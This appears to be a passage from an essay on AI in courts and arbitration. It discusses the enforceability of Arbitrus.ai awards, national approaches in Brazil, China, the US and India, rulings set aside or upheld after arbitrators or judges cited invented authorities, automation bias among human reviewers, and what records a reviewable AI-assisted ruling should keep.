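A party who wins before Arbitrus.ai may still need a court to enforce the award. Evans concludes that US courts can't enforce an award that no human has reviewed, and law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable. Whatever its software can do, Arbitrus.ai is best understood as a proposal until a court rules otherwise.

### Courts in Brazil, China and the United States

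Public courts can't rely on consent, because a defendant doesn't choose to be sued. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares three countries that have taken different approaches. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who belonged to the working group on Brazil's rules for generative AI, which gives her inside knowledge and perhaps a favourable view of them.

Brazil has strong central governance and unified digital records, and its courts are building their own generative AI systems. National rules classify uses of AI by risk. They forbid some, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others. A litigant can look up these rules to see what a court may do with AI. But he can't learn from them whether a tool summarised his file or drafted his judgment, so he also needs a notice in the case itself.

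Chinese courts have gone further in automating judicial work. The Same Type Case Reference system finds similar cases, analyses them and drafts judgments, and some regions offer "robojudges" or self-service mediation. Such a system could disclose the list of cases it treated as similar, which would be very useful. A tenant who received that list could argue that her case differs from the others, but if only the judge receives it, she has to guess which comparison counted against her.

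US courts have been more cautious, and each largely makes its own arrangements, so what litigants can learn about the tools varies. A defendant assessed with COMPAS sees a score but not the formula. Press reports have named the drafting tool that judges in Los Angeles are testing. Elsewhere, a party may have to ask the court whether it uses any such tools.

Of the three, Brazil's approach gives litigants the best starting point, because they can hold every court to the same published rules. Disclosure may also affect groups differently. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which Black participants rated the legitimacy of AI-assisted judging notably higher than white and Hispanic participants did. A court that says little about its use of AI because it assumes everyone will distrust the technology may be wrong about part of its public.

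### The Quebec award

On 22 April 2026 a Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because it concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, concerned a care home's claim for about $1.2 million from a public health body. The care home's agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the health body refused to pay. The care home argued that Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from shortening the normal three-year limit for lawsuits. The arbitrator disagreed and dismissed the claim.

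He supported this conclusion with five authorities that did not exist: a law article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, nobody could find the article, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such award. The closest real case concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, but the arbitrator had cited it as a contractual limit. He also mentioned other cases, but only when summarising the parties' arguments.

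The health body objected that nobody had presented expert evidence of AI use. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Every authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the outcome. The parties had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his decision. Sheehan ordered them to choose a new one within 60 days.

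The arbitrator's result may well have been correct. Sheehan rejected the care home's separate argument that it violated public policy, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted contractual notice deadlines. A new arbitrator could reach the same conclusion using real authorities. The award was set aside because of how the arbitrator had produced it, and a good justification from someone else could not make it valid.

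The judgment's weak point is its inference from the invented citations that the arbitrator delegated the decision to a machine. The citations prove that he didn't check his sources. But he could have decided the case himself and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases, which would be careless but not delegation. A log of his queries would have settled the question.

Sheehan limited the ruling. He accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks, and wrote that minor AI use or a less important error could lead to a different result. He also left open what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court may uphold a decision because it is right.

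This kind of evidence will become rarer, because the best models already invent few statutes and software can remove invented cases before anyone sees the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors. An arbitrator who signed a draft without reading it would probably have kept his award if its five citations had been real.

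US law gives parties less room to challenge an award. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would overturn one. In LaPaglia v. Valve, the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without ruling on the accusation that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT. A month later, the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly.

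### FJL v TGO

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ordered that the children stay at their current school while the father pursued his appeals. The father challenged that order before three judges.

Both sides agreed that the acting judge's ruling contained 11 discrepancies. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", didn't exist, yet the ruling cited it in five paragraphs. The ruling attributed some of the wrong references to the mother's lawyer, who had never supplied them.

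All three judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Two found it correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman, writing separately, called AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Nobody had heard his side, and she thought it improper to question him without the parties present.

Opperman said that if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that this infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She then decided the matter afresh with real authorities and reached the same result. She also said she would send her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so that it could investigate her observations.

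She argued that invented authorities are worse in a ruling than in a lawyer's brief, because an opponent normally checks the brief before the judge relies on it. Nobody has the same chance to check a ruling before it takes effect. This supports running the citation checks before the ruling is signed, since a parent who has to appeal to expose a fictitious case has already lost months and money.

### India's draft regulations and stricter rule

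India's Supreme Court is stricter. In Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank, decided on 2 July 2026 and quoted in Opperman's opinion, it held that courts must set aside a decision "even if an iota" of fake material entered the process, whether or not the material influenced the result.

| Court | Its approach to invented authorities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Superior Court | Asks how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award | A new arbitrator decides |
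| High Court of South Africa, two judges | Ask whether the order was correct | The order stands |
| High Court of South Africa, Opperman | Decides afresh with real authorities | The order stands |
| Supreme Court of India | Sets the decision aside whatever its influence | The case starts again |

The Indian rule is easy to apply, and it gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. It also makes parties bear the consequences of a mistake that may not have affected the outcome. In the South African case, it would have overturned an order that three judges thought right, and left the children's school uncertain in the middle of the year. Opperman's approach is better wherever the reviewing court can decide the case afresh. Sheehan lacked that power, because Quebec law forbids courts from reviewing the merits of an arbitral award.

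India's Supreme Court published its Draft Regulations for the Use of AI in Courts on 3 June. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls the 57 regulations the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses. The draft requires AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and makes the human decision-maker solely accountable. It also forbids anyone to submit AI output as independent evidence without disclosing that AI produced it. The regulations were still in draft on 14 September 2026.

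A phrase like "strictly subservient" doesn't show where assistance ends. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, draws a test from a case about his own work. As a trainee, he wrote the first draft of an arbitral award, and the losing party sued when it found out. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. It upheld the award because the parties had agreed to Milo's assistance and the arbitrator had directed and revised the work. The court's test also suits software, but applying it would require records of how the software was used, whereas the court could ask Milo and the arbitrator what each had done.

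### Whether a reviewer can correct the machine

Apart from Arbitrus.ai, the systems described here rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes. Gorer warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators will come to validate decisions instead of making them. The post cites behavioural research in support but gives no figures.

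The modest effects of risk scores in *Man and Machine* suggest that judges don't defer to every machine. But a judge can ignore a score without doing any extra work, while a reviewer who rejects a draft ruling has to replace its reasons with her own. The pressure to agree with a draft is therefore probably stronger, especially late in the day when she has many more to review.

The advertised savings don't by themselves prove that reviewers will skim. Gandall and colleagues suppose that, excluding the hearing, an efficient human arbitrator spends three hours on the exchange of evidence, five on the briefs and ten on writing the opinion. A 40% saving on those 18 hours is about seven hours. An arbitrator could save that much on the writing alone and still read every page, or save it by reading summaries instead of the briefs, and the final award would look the same either way.

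Publishing how often reviewers overturn the machine, as Travers Smith suggests, would be of limited help, because courts with the same rate can differ in how well they correct errors. Suppose two courts each review 1,000 drafts and change the result in 30, so both report a rate of 3%. In the first court, 30 drafts were wrong and the reviewers corrected them all. In the second, 60 were wrong. The reviewers corrected 20, missed 40 and wrongly changed 10 that had been right, leaving 50 wrong rulings.

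An auditor can tell these courts apart by planting errors. The auditor takes old files whose correct outcome is clear, inserts a mistake into some of the drafts, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The same test can compare working methods. Suppose one group of reviewers reads the file and records a view before seeing the draft, and catches 70 of 100 planted errors. Another group starts with the draft and catches 45 of 100. The standard error of that 25-point gap is about seven points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the court should withhold the draft until the reviewer has recorded a view.

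Explanations need testing as well, because they can increase trust in wrong answers along with right ones. For example, reviewers who see only the machine's result might accept 80% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones. With full written reasons, they might accept 90% of correct drafts and 60% of wrong ones, which means they would catch 40% of the errors instead of 60%. In a survey, they would probably still say the reasons were helpful.

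There is good reason to expect this from fluent legal prose, since advocates rated Vichara's after-the-fact explanations highly. An explanation is most useful to a reviewer when it gives her something to check, such as a date, a quoted passage or the other possible reading of a statute, rather than mainly persuading her to agree.

### What a reviewable file must contain

A party who wants to challenge a ruling needs more than its text. The court or arbitration body should keep a file with at least these items:

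| Item | What a party can check with it |
|---|---|
| The steps that used AI, with the model version, settings and instructions | Whether the use was lawful, and whether an expert can rerun the case |
| The case papers as the model received them | Whether a document was missing or garbled |
| The machine's summaries and the parties' corrections | Whether a correction reached the reviewer |
| The retrieved passages, search scores, cut-off and excluded sources | Whether the controlling authority reached the model |
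| The conflicts found in the law and who resolved them | Whether someone with the power to choose a reading did so |
| The results of the citation checks | Whether each source exists, was in force and supports the claim |
| The first draft and all later versions, with times | What the human changed, and whether the outcome came before the search |
| The reviewer's own note, written before opening the draft | Whether she exercised her own judgment |
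| The audit results for that model version | Whether irrelevant features change its rulings |

Software can record most of this automatically, so the file should cost little even for a €200 claim. The reviewer's note takes some effort, but three sentences are enough to show which facts she thought decisive. The recorded times can show that a reviewer didn't read a draft, for example if she had 40 pages open for only two minutes. They can't show that she did read it, because a draft left open all afternoon may have been behind another window.

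Few litigants could use the whole file without help. The ruling should therefore include a plain-language statement of what the machine did, what the human did and how to request the rest of the file. In the EU, such a statement would also help a court answer someone who invokes the right to an explanation.

Judges and arbitrators may object that drafts belong to their private deliberations. The Quebec Superior Court treats this confidentiality as a serious duty, meant to ensure that an award reflects the opinion of the arbitrators alone. When software wrote the first draft, disclosing it can serve the same purpose, because comparing it with the final text shows how much of the ruling came from the arbitrator. A reasonable compromise is to give the parties the other items at once and keep the drafts and the reviewer's note under seal. A court could then open them if a party presents a serious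 reason to doubt the review.

The file has to last at least as long as the right to challenge the ruling. In Quebec, parties have three months to ask a court to set aside an award, and the care home and its association filed their applications only days before the deadline. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence will often be gone before the losing party finds a lawyer.
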